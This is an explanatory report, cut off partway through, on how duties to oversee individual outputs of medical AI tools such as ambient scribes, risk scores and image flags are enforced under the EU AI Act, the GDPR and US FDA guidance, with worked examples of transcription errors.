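# How medical AI oversight duties are enforced on individual model outputs

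## What does it mean to oversee a single output of a medical AI?

Hospitals and clinics use AI to estimate a patient's risk of developing sepsis, flag scans that may show a bleed, draft clinic notes and, in at least one American state, renew prescriptions. Laws, accreditation standards and professional guidance in Europe and the United States require or recommend that people oversee these systems. Much of that oversight applies to the system as a whole. A regulator clears it, a hospital committee approves it, and an analyst tracks its accuracy from month to month. Patients, however, encounter only individual results. In this report, an *output* is one result that an AI system produces about one patient, and *output-level oversight* means checking, recording or being accountable for individual outputs.

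In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity, explicitly assigned to a person who monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms rarer or milder. This definition is demanding when applied to a single output, because someone must see the result in time to intervene, know enough to tell that it is wrong, and have the authority to change it.

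### One wrong dose

In an invented case, a patient tells a doctor at a clinic visit that he takes 15 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, every morning. The doctor's *ambient scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, records the dose as 50 mg. The doctor skims the draft and signs it. Three weeks later, a colleague who has never met the patient renews the prescription, takes the dose from the medication list and orders 50 mg. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a wrong dose in a signed note can reappear in the next medication list.

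Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains how such a draft is produced. A microphone picks up sound, and the device converts it into numbers. Speech-recognition software turns the numbers into a transcript, choosing words that fit both the audio and the patterns in its training data. Where people mumble or talk over each other, several sequences of words may fit. Further software labels the speakers, and if it mislabels them, the note can record a doctor's question as something the patient reported. A language model then converts the transcript into a note in the required format. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so if "fifteen" becomes "fifty" in the transcript, no later stage can check it against the conversation.

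Real scribes make errors of this kind. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) recounts a case in England's National Health Service (NHS) in which a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. In another, the scribe dropped "null" from the result "null demyelination", and a patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a clinic that works in Dutch, mentions that the stomach drug pantoprazole came out as *plantenzorg*, "plant care". Any reader would notice "plant care", but a busy doctor has no reason to question a plausible dose of a real drug.

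### Four points of enforcement

A duty to oversee the steroid note can be enforced before the note is released, in the record, in a later audit, and through consequences for people or companies.

The software holds the note back until the doctor signs it. A софтware step that keeps an output from taking effect until someone meets a set condition is a *release gate*. The doctor's check at this gate is *prospective review*, because it comes before the output affects care. In the invented case, the gate worked as designed, because the note wasn't released until the doctor signed it. But the doctor could still have signed without comparing the dose with the patient's own words. Reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

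A reviewer who notices an error may still fail to correct it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His general practice used software to summarise incoming documents. The software had produced an entry that falsely listed type 2 diabetes, probable heart disease and several drugs with doses, and gave the originating hospital's location as "Health City". The practice required a person to review every document. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was distracted and saved the uncorrected version.

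The man could trace the diagnosis because the entry carried a label naming the AI tool. An *audit record* goes further than a label by storing the data someone needs to reconstruct one output and what people did with it. For the steroid note, it would have to include the draft, the signed version, the signer's name and the time, and preferably the audio or the transcript. Nobody can tell from the signed note alone whether the software transcribed the audio wrongly, the patient misspoke or the doctor mistyped. Some of this material may be stored outside the medical record. Kuhn notes that manufacturers and health systems may keep recordings, transcripts and drafts, which can matter in litigation.

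An audit is a form of *retrospective review* because it examines outputs that have already taken effect. In a *sampling audit*, a hospital that cannot re-check every note examines a chosen fraction and estimates the error rate of the rest. It can also count the *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. This rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that reviewers who edit very little may have accurate drafts or may not be reading closely. Omissions are an even harder problem, since nothing in a note marks what is missing. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors after a note is signed into later notes, referrals and orders, where the steroid dose would cause harm.

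Patients currently do some of this auditing. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, reports in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that it heard from several people who had noticed scribe errors that a professional had missed. If the patient also misses such an error, it may stay in the record.

Then someone has to be held responsible for the 50 mg error. Kuhn holds clinicians responsible for the notes they sign, including those a scribe drafted. But the colleague who renewed the prescription also relied on the number, the hospital chose the scribe and set how much time doctors get to read drafts, and the manufacturer built software that confused two doses. Consequences might include a corrected record, a report to a regulator, suspension of the tool, a disciplinary case or a claim for damages. Healthwatch England asks for clarity about the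 roles of manufacturers, health services, professionals and regulators, and about liability for mistakes.

### How different outputs reach care

A scribe's note has an unusually clear point at which a person can stop it. Another kind of output, the *risk score*, is a number, such as the estimated chance that a patient on a ward will deteriorate. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert, which a nurse or doctor weighs before examining or treating the patient. Such alerts are a form of *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. A score below the threshold triggers no alert, so a falsely low score can go unreviewed.

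An *image flag* marks a scan as suspicious, often by moving it up the radiologist's worklist. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes this use for head CT, chest X-rays and stroke imaging, among others. The radiologist may still read every scan in full, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* argues, about a tool for suspected bleeding in the brain, that changing the order of patients changes when they receive care. If the software misses a bleed, that scan may wait behind the ones it flagged.

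A *drafted note or message* takes effect when a clinician signs or sends it. A *proposed order* is a request for a drug, a test or a referral that the software prepares for signature. In February 2026, Epic, a large American maker of health-record software, released a feature that drafts the visit note and queues orders from the same conversation. According to Epic's product page, *AI for Clinicians*, the clinician then verifies the orders, edits them as needed and signs. If the misheard steroid dose were in an order, it would become a prescription as soon as the clinician signed, without a colleague's involvement or a three-week delay.

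An *autonomous action* takes effect with no clinician approving it first. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. Autonomy comes in degrees, though. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide that accompanies the codes American doctors use for billing, sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and the panel in charge of it accepted revised definitions in May 2026. An earlier version, the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, split the autonomous class into three levels:

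- At Level I the software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a clinician must act to carry it out.
- At Level II the software sets the diagnosis or plan in motion and gives a clinician an alert or a chance to override it.
- At Level III the software starts managing the patient, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it.

On this scale, a clinician who ignores an output stops it at Level I but lets it through at Level III.

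### Who does the overseeing

The *manufacturer* makes the AI system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, calls the manufacturer the "provider", which in American health care means a clinician or a hospital. The *deployer*, also the Act's term, is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, usually the hospital. The *reviewer* is the clinician who must look at an output before or after it takes effect. *Regulators* decide whether a manufacturer may sell a medical product and can later restrict or withdraw it. *Accreditors* judge hospitals against a set of standards.

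Gaube and colleagues divide oversight of software that flags bleeding and other urgent findings on head CT among three groups. The reporting radiologist monitors single outputs in real time and can ignore or override them. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review outputs across many cases, and can suspend the tool or demand retraining. Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies enforce the rules that bind everyone else. These groups have to share information, because a radiologist who sees the same false flag every week can correct each report but cannot retrain the model. One person may also hold two roles at once, as the radiologist does when using and overseeing the flag under the same time pressure.

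### Approved systems, unchecked outputs

In that scheme, only the radiologist routinely looks at one patient's result before it affects care. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting gap and proposes software, so far untested in live care, that would check each action an AI proposes. The people who govern a hospital's decision support approve the rules that generate alerts, but such governance "does not adjudicate each firing". Registries document a system before it goes into use. Monitoring typically detects drift, a change in performance over time, across a whole population and after the outputs have taken effect.

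A model's average accuracy does not show whether a particular result is right. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) consider a pneumonia detector with 95% sensitivity (it flags 95 of every 100 people who have pneumonia) and 90% specificity (it clears 90 of every 100 who do not). If 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia, the detector flags 95 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Of these 185 flags, 90 are wrong, and the two percentages do not show which. A probability for each patient is more informative than a flag, as Toma and Yusupov acknowledge. But even when a probability of 0.87 is well calibrated, 13 in 100 patients with that score do not have the disease, and a clinician still has to decide about the individual patient. Models with similar overall performance can also give very different predictions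 for the same person, as *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* illustrates for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein.

Average accuracy does not measure whether doctors check an AI's outputs. An AI scribe whose drafts are 99% correct would have the same accuracy after a year in a clinic where doctors read every line as in one where they sign without reading.

Effective care can also distort the figures. If a risk alert prompts a nurse to act in time to prevent the predicted deterioration, the alert looks false. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a beneficial alert can thus weaken the measured link between predictions and outcomes. To interpret the trend, a hospital needs records of single outputs that show which alerts people acted on.

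System-level monitoring is still necessary. A radiologist who sees the software miss one bleed cannot tell whether it misses more of them in a particular group of patients. Gaube and colleagues assign the search for such patterns to the people who look across cases, but they also warn that aggregated figures can mask clinically important errors.

### Silent, in the loop, on the loop

Whether a reviewer sees an output in time depends on how the hospital sets up the system. Poursoltan and colleagues classify these setups by how outputs affect care and how people oversee those outputs.

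In *silent deployment*, the tool runs in the background on current patients. The hospital logs the outputs but does not show them to decision-makers or use them to guide care, so a wrong dose in a draft does not reach the patient. Evaluators compare the outputs with what happened or with another reference standard.

In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a member of the health system's staff reviews the outputs and decides whether and how to use them. The English patients who found mistakes in their own records were therefore outside the loop, even when no one else caught the error.

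In a *human-on-the-loop* arrangement, the tool starts an action without prior human review, and staff oversee it asynchronously. Cases that meet preset criteria for uncertainty or exception go to a person, and staff may review some of the other actions soon after they occur. Poursoltan and colleagues add an *automated* arrangement, in which the tool performs tasks at scale and hands certain cases to a person. The hospital should have set the criteria for these handovers beforehand, possibly by first using the tool in a human-on-the-loop arrangement. Their examples include the following.

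| Arrangement | Risk prediction | Generated text or speech |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | A sepsis model runs without displaying its estimates to clinicians | The tool drafts replies to patient messages that users never see |
| Human-in-the-loop | A clinician reviews a deterioration alert before outreach, tests or treatment | A clinician reviews a draft note before using it |
| Human-on-the-loop | The model starts outreach or triage, and staff later review flagged or sampled cases | A conversational system answers patients' common questions, and staff later review selected conversations |
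| Automated | The model triggers a predefined, low-risk action | The system extracts data from charts and escalates some cases to staff |

A hospital need not move through these in order, and Poursoltan and colleagues think that for many uses a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement permanently. The choice determines which of the four points of enforcement matters most. With a person in the loop, enforcement depends mostly on the check before release. With a person on the loop, there is no such check, so the record has to be complete and the audit has to be quick enough for staff to correct an action while they still can.

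A single product can fall under two of these headings. Software that reorders a radiologist's worklist changes the queue before anyone has reviewed the new order, so the ordering is human-on-the-loop at best. The diagnosis is still human-in-the-loop because a radiologist reads every scan. If a hospital classes the whole tool as human-in-the-loop, it leaves the time each scan waits to be read unsupervised.

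## What does European law require for each output, and from when?

The EU AI Act gives both the manufacturer and the hospital duties when software at a European hospital marks a head CT as a probable bleed and moves it to the top of the radiologist's worklist. As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For software like the bleed detector, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

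Under the Act, these duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, and a medical tool can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that product law requires a third party to assess before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including the EU's Medical Device Regulation and a parallel regulation on laboratory tests. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, carries out the assessment. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs one, so the bleed detector qualifies. The second way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, such as emergency patient triage, that can make a system high-risk whatever kind of product it is.

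### From the log to the overseer

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the text with its new dates). The logs must capture events that help people identify risks, the manufacturer follow its product after sale and the hospital monitor it in use. The article does not list the fields a bleed detector must log, so it does not specify whether the entry for the 3 a.m. flag includes the score, the software version or the name of the radiologist who opened the scan.

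Article 13 requires the manufacturer to supply instructions for use. They must cover the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, how to interpret its output, what oversight it needs, and how to collect and store the logs. If the detector often misses very thin bleeds, the radiologist should be able to learn that from the instructions.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the amended text, sets out two kinds of measure. The manufacturer can build a safeguard into the software, such as a button that returns a scan to its original place in the queue. It can also specify a measure for the hospital to carry out, such as having a radiologist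 read every unflagged scan within an hour.

The hospital's own duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must, among other things:

- use the system in line with its instructions;
- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and if there is reason to think that even correct use may present a risk, suspend it and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities;
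- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

A junior doctor who is not allowed to change the worklist order arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, and a radiologist covering three hospitals alone at night may lack the required support. But the article leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources, and sets no staffing level or minimum time per scan.

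Six months is short for a medical record. A patient who learns a year later that the software missed a bleed may find that the log is gone, unless other law required the hospital to keep it longer. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so a patient or an authority has some room to argue that six months was too short. If the log is on the manufacturer's servers, Article 19 puts a similar six-month duty on the manufacturer.

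The July amendment did not change the wording of these articles, but it added a power that could change how they apply to devices. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties are affected. The power covers logging, instructions and design for oversight, so the Commission could decide that device law already covers what the manufacturer has to build. Because Article 26 is outside the power, the Commission could not use it to release a hospital from assigning an overseer.

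### Must a person check every output?

People often summarise the Act as a rule that a human must check everything a high-risk system produces. The text does not support that summary. Article 14(4) requires the manufacturer to supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
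- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

These are all abilities, and a radiologist who never looks at the 3 a.m. flag still has the ability to override it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign someone to oversight but doesn't specify how many outputs that person must look at or when.

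The Act has a rule about single outputs, but it covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12(3) requires the log to identify those people. Double verification is not required in policing, migration and border control where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

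Article 14 spells out a check of every output for one technology but not for a diagnosis, a risk score or a triage category, so it is hard to read such a check into the article's general wording. A human-on-the-loop arrangement, with review only afterwards, does not in itself breach Article 14 or 26. An authority investigating a missed bleed would have to show something more, such as that nobody competent held the oversight role. The Act also does not guarantee that the authority will have a record of who looked at the scan.

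A check of each output can still become binding, because Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow the instructions for use. If the manufacturer specifies that a radiologist must confirm every flag before anyone acts on it, a hospital that skips the step breaks the law. The duty therefore depends largely on the product's instructions, and could differ between two competing bleed detectors. Manufacturers have a reason to require review of every output, since adding the requirement takes them little effort and the hospital supplies the radiologists' time. A notified body could object that no hospital could carry out such a check in practice, but it is unclear whether notified bodies will do so.

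The ability to override also depends on timing, because an overseer can reverse an output "in any particular situation" only if it reaches them while it still matters. For software that acts within seconds and cannot undo what it has done, review before release may be the only way to make overriding possible. That is a reasonable reading, but the duty does not yet apply and no court has ruled on it. The ability to override also doesn't help when the software misses a bleed, because there is no flag to override. Only the monitoring in the first item of the list covers that case.

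Much will depend on how strictly authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight works. The bleed detector might pass a checklist because it has an override button and the hospital has named an overseer. An experiment might mix wrong flags into a radiologist's worklist and count how many the radiologist catches. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could narrow the choice of tests.

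### The timetable after July 2026

The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, the delay was caused by late technical standards and by member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The dates that matter for hospitals are now as follows.

| Date | What happens |
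|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty on AI literacy began to apply; a weaker version replaced it on 27 July 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can limit the Act's duties on device AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses, such as emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment |
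| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Some products fall under both headings. For example, emergency department triage software may be both a medical device and an Annex III use. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer of such a product follows the assessment procedure in device law, but Article 113, which sets the dates, has no rule for the overlap. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI*, commenting on a March 2026 draft with the same two dates, noted that the Annex III group may include some medical devices. A cautious hospital would plan for the earlier date, December 2027.

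The starting dates also exclude much of the AI that hospitals already use. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition of "operator", which covers deployers, so hospitals are exempt as well as manufacturers. The exemption applies by type and model, so if one unit is lawfully sold in July 2028, identical units sold in 2029 are also exempt.

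In a private clinic, an unchanged bleed detector could stay outside the high-risk duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged. Many European hospitals are public, but the Act does not define "public authority", and a hospital that a charity runs under a public contract could argue that it is or is not one. Frequent software updates may matter more in practice, since any update that significantly changes the design ends the exemption.

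### Scribes and administrative tools

An ambient scribe that only transcribes a consultation and arranges the words into a note usually falls outside both high-risk classes. Its manufacturer does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, so it is not a medical device, and Annex III does not list clinical documentation. Most software that books appointments, plans beds or suggests billing codes also falls outside both classes. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will still not apply to these tools in 2027 or 2028. The Act therefore requires no human oversight of the tool in the earlier example, where the doctor signed for 50 mg of prednisolone.

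A tool's classification depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. If a scribe also proposes a diagnosis or a drug dose from the conversation, it begins to inform treatment and may become a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. An administrative tool becomes high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess people's eligibility for healthcare services, because Annex III of the AI Act lists that use.

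The July amendment added a rule that AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component. Under a companion rule, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. A scribe that confuses 15 mg with 50 mg can endanger health, but the companion rule makes a difference only if the scribe is part of a product that itself needs third-party assessment, so it has no effect on stand-alone scribes.

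The marking duty in Article 50(2) may already apply to the scribe's individual outputs. It requires manufacturers of systems that generate synthetic text to mark that text, in machine-readable form, as artificially generated. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The article exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and a manufacturer could argue that a faithful summary of a conversation fits that exemption. Even where the duty applies, the mark does not show whether anyone has read the text.

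### What binds hospitals today

Until the high-risk duties begin, a hospital's obligations for a single output come mostly from older law. The Medical Device Regulation already requires the bleed detector's manufacturer to manage the device's risks, supply instructions and monitor its performance after sale. The regulation places few duties on hospitals that buy devices and more on those that build their own. National law largely governs how hospital staff use a device.

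Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception based on consent or contract applies, a patient can still demand that a person intervene. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that organisations planning oversight take cues from the GDPR, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

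A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a patient might argue that a hospital has automated a decision if its staff routinely follow a risk score. The GDPR also entitles patients to have inaccurate personal data corrected. A patient who finds the wrong steroid dose in the record can already invoke this right, whether or not the scribe counts as high-risk.

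The third obligation is AI literacy, which applies to every deployer and every kind of AI system, including scribes. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering people's training and the setting, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital that trains its radiologists on automation bias has probably done enough, even if one of them keeps accepting every AI flag.

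### Who will be able to fine whom

The national authority that already polices medical devices will normally enforce the rules for device AI. From the relevant starting date, a manufacturer or hospital that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital may be fined in one country but exempt in another.

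The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose makers also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but the amended Article 75 excludes systems related to regulated products, including medical devices. If an AI company sold a scribe built on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the company, and national authorities would still supervise the hospital. For the bleed detector, national authorities supervise both the manufacturer and the hospital.

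An authority can impose a fine only if it identifies a breach of duty, such as a missing overseer, deleted logs or ignored instructions. A wrong or unread output is not enough on its own. Data protection authorities can already fine organisations up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for violating patients' rights under the GDPR. Rules on reporting serious incidents and compensating patients are separate from these fines.

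### One law or two

Whether the AI Act should apply to device software at all is still in dispute. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a revision of the device regulations that would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The Act's high-risk duties apply to Section A products alongside the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into the product law instead.

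Supporters of the move object to double regulation. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* argues that complying with two regimes would complicate matters for manufacturers and delay new products. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move all Section A products to Section B as part of the Digital Omnibus. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, defended the vote in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. It argued that Parliament had not deleted or weakened the high-risk requirements for devices, and that these would reach manufacturers through one law.

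Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by contrast, warned that under the same amendments devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 also address the complaint about duplication. They explain that the AI Act deals with risks particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and that manufacturers may manage these risks within the risk and quality systems that device law already requires.

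Negotiators had expected a deal on the Omnibus in late April 2026, but the disagreement over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to apply, and MedTech Europe concedes that the Council's position prevailed. Devices stayed in Section A of the annex, and machinery moved to Section B.

Under the machinery compromise, the Commission has to copy the AI Act's design requirements, including logging and human oversight, into machinery law by August 2028. It also has to copy the manufacturer's duties on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting, but not Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use AI systems. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the manufacturer would still have to make the bleed detector overseeable, but EU law would no longer require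 the hospital to keep the detector's logs, suspend its use or assign a competent person to oversee it. Industry's argument that the requirements survive is therefore persuasive for manufacturers' duties but much weaker for the duties closest to the individual output, unless the revised device regulations add equivalents for hospitals.

Parliament's public health committee has approved a largely unchanged version of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council reached a political agreement on 8 December 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In a statement the same day, *Medizinprodukte*, the German association of testing companies, TÜV-Verband, welcomed parts of the Council's position but warned that fewer independent assessments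 and weaker safety requirements for AI would create safety gaps. The association's members have a commercial interest in assessments, as device makers do in avoiding them. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a single text, devices remain in Section A and hospitals should plan for August 2028.

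## What does United States law require before an output is used?

No general federal law in the United States requires a clinician to check each result of a medical AI before it affects care. Federal law mostly governs the product, particularly whether its manufacturer needs permission to sell it. Duties to review individual results come mainly from the states, and the strictest apply to insurers that want to refuse payment.

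### When software counts as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software meant to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device, so manufacturers can sell it without FDA review. The agency explains how it reads that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document that it revised in January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, reproduces the text. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

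- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

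The bleed detector fails the first criterion because it analyses a scan. Some risk scores also fail it because they analyse a pattern of readings. The FDA counts one blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings is therefore a device, even if it takes those readings from the health record. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion.

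The fourth criterion comes closest to output-level oversight. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer meet it by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected input.

One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, shows how much this can require. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the underlying studies. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the doctor cannot see which information it took from the record, how the training and test cases were distributed by breast density or ethnicity, or which variables drove the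 recommendation. The doctor could disagree with a suggestion but could not check it without this information.

### One recommendation, and no time to check it

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician a single specific recommendation was a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that developers seemed to need to provide a list of options even when only one made clinical sense.

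The 2026 guidance relaxes this through *enforcement discretion*, meaning that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may recommend one approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, as Covington notes, and it has not defined "clinically appropriate". The FDA could later decide to treat software sold under this policy as a device.

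Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) suggests that opponents might also challenge the policy in court, because the FDA published the revision without first inviting public comment, a route meant for minor changes.

Small differences in what the software does can move it across the boundary, as the FDA's own examples illustrate.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
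|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion | A professional considers the result without urgency |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | The decision is time-critical |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | The estimate supports planning before surgery |
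| Detects possible sepsis and sends an alert | Regulated device | It gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Enforcement discretion | It works from the radiologist's findings, and a professional finalises the summary |
| Does the same but also analyses the scan | Regulated device | It processes a medical image |

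The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions because, it says, a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and urgency increases automation bias. In 2022 the agency dealt with urgency under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation. It now does so mainly under the fourth, and on 29 January 2026 it reissued the guidance to delete a leftover reference. The practical result is much the same, but the change ties the rule more clearly to whether a person can check the output.

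Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls this point controversial. Physicians make urgent decisions throughout their working day, and the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, which is thin evidence for a rule about hospitals. Even so, a nurse with two minutes to respond to a sepsis alert cannot study how the manufacturer validated it, whatever the literature on automation bias shows. A more serious weakness is that the FDA does not define "time-critical". Its examples include a prediction of an event in the next 24 hours, but also a prediction, with no stated time limit, that a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital.

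### Reviewable software, unreviewed outputs

The fourth criterion concerns whether the manufacturer intends the software to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations. If a treatment-planning tool showed its inputs, sources and reasoning on a page behind a button, and no doctor at a particular hospital opened that page all year, this would not by itself make the tool a device. The FDA does not track how often doctors open such pages, and federal law bars it from interfering with a practitioner's choice to use a legally marketed device for a patient.

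Several of the FDA's examples of single recommendations describe an output that a professional should review, revise and finalise. In FDA guidance, however, "should" indicates a recommendation, and the document creates no enforceable duties. A manufacturer could build the expected workflow with an edit box and a signature field, but neither would show that the signer had read the text.

When the FDA clears a sepsis alert as a device, it has examined evidence about the product, which partly makes up for the nurse's inability to check the alert under pressure. But clearance does not establish whether anyone looked at the alert for a particular patient. The FDA has not examined software excluded from device regulation, so the patient depends even more on a clinician's check that no federal agency verifies.

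An ambient scribe may fall outside this scheme. Covington notes that the FDA has previously classed some clinical documentation functions as administrative support, which does not have to meet the four criteria. It remains unclear which other documentation tools the FDA would treat this way. The guidance also does not address AI-generated prescription renewals or referral letters.

In August 2026, the FDA began asking how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's approach would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Software for patients could rank higher because patients cannot check what it tells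 them. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower the function's rank.

The paper also raises the possibility of having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs after sale. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. Innolitics, which advises device manufacturers, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for reducing testing before sale, because patients would receive faulty outputs before reviewers found them in a sample. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

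### What Texas requires of the clinician

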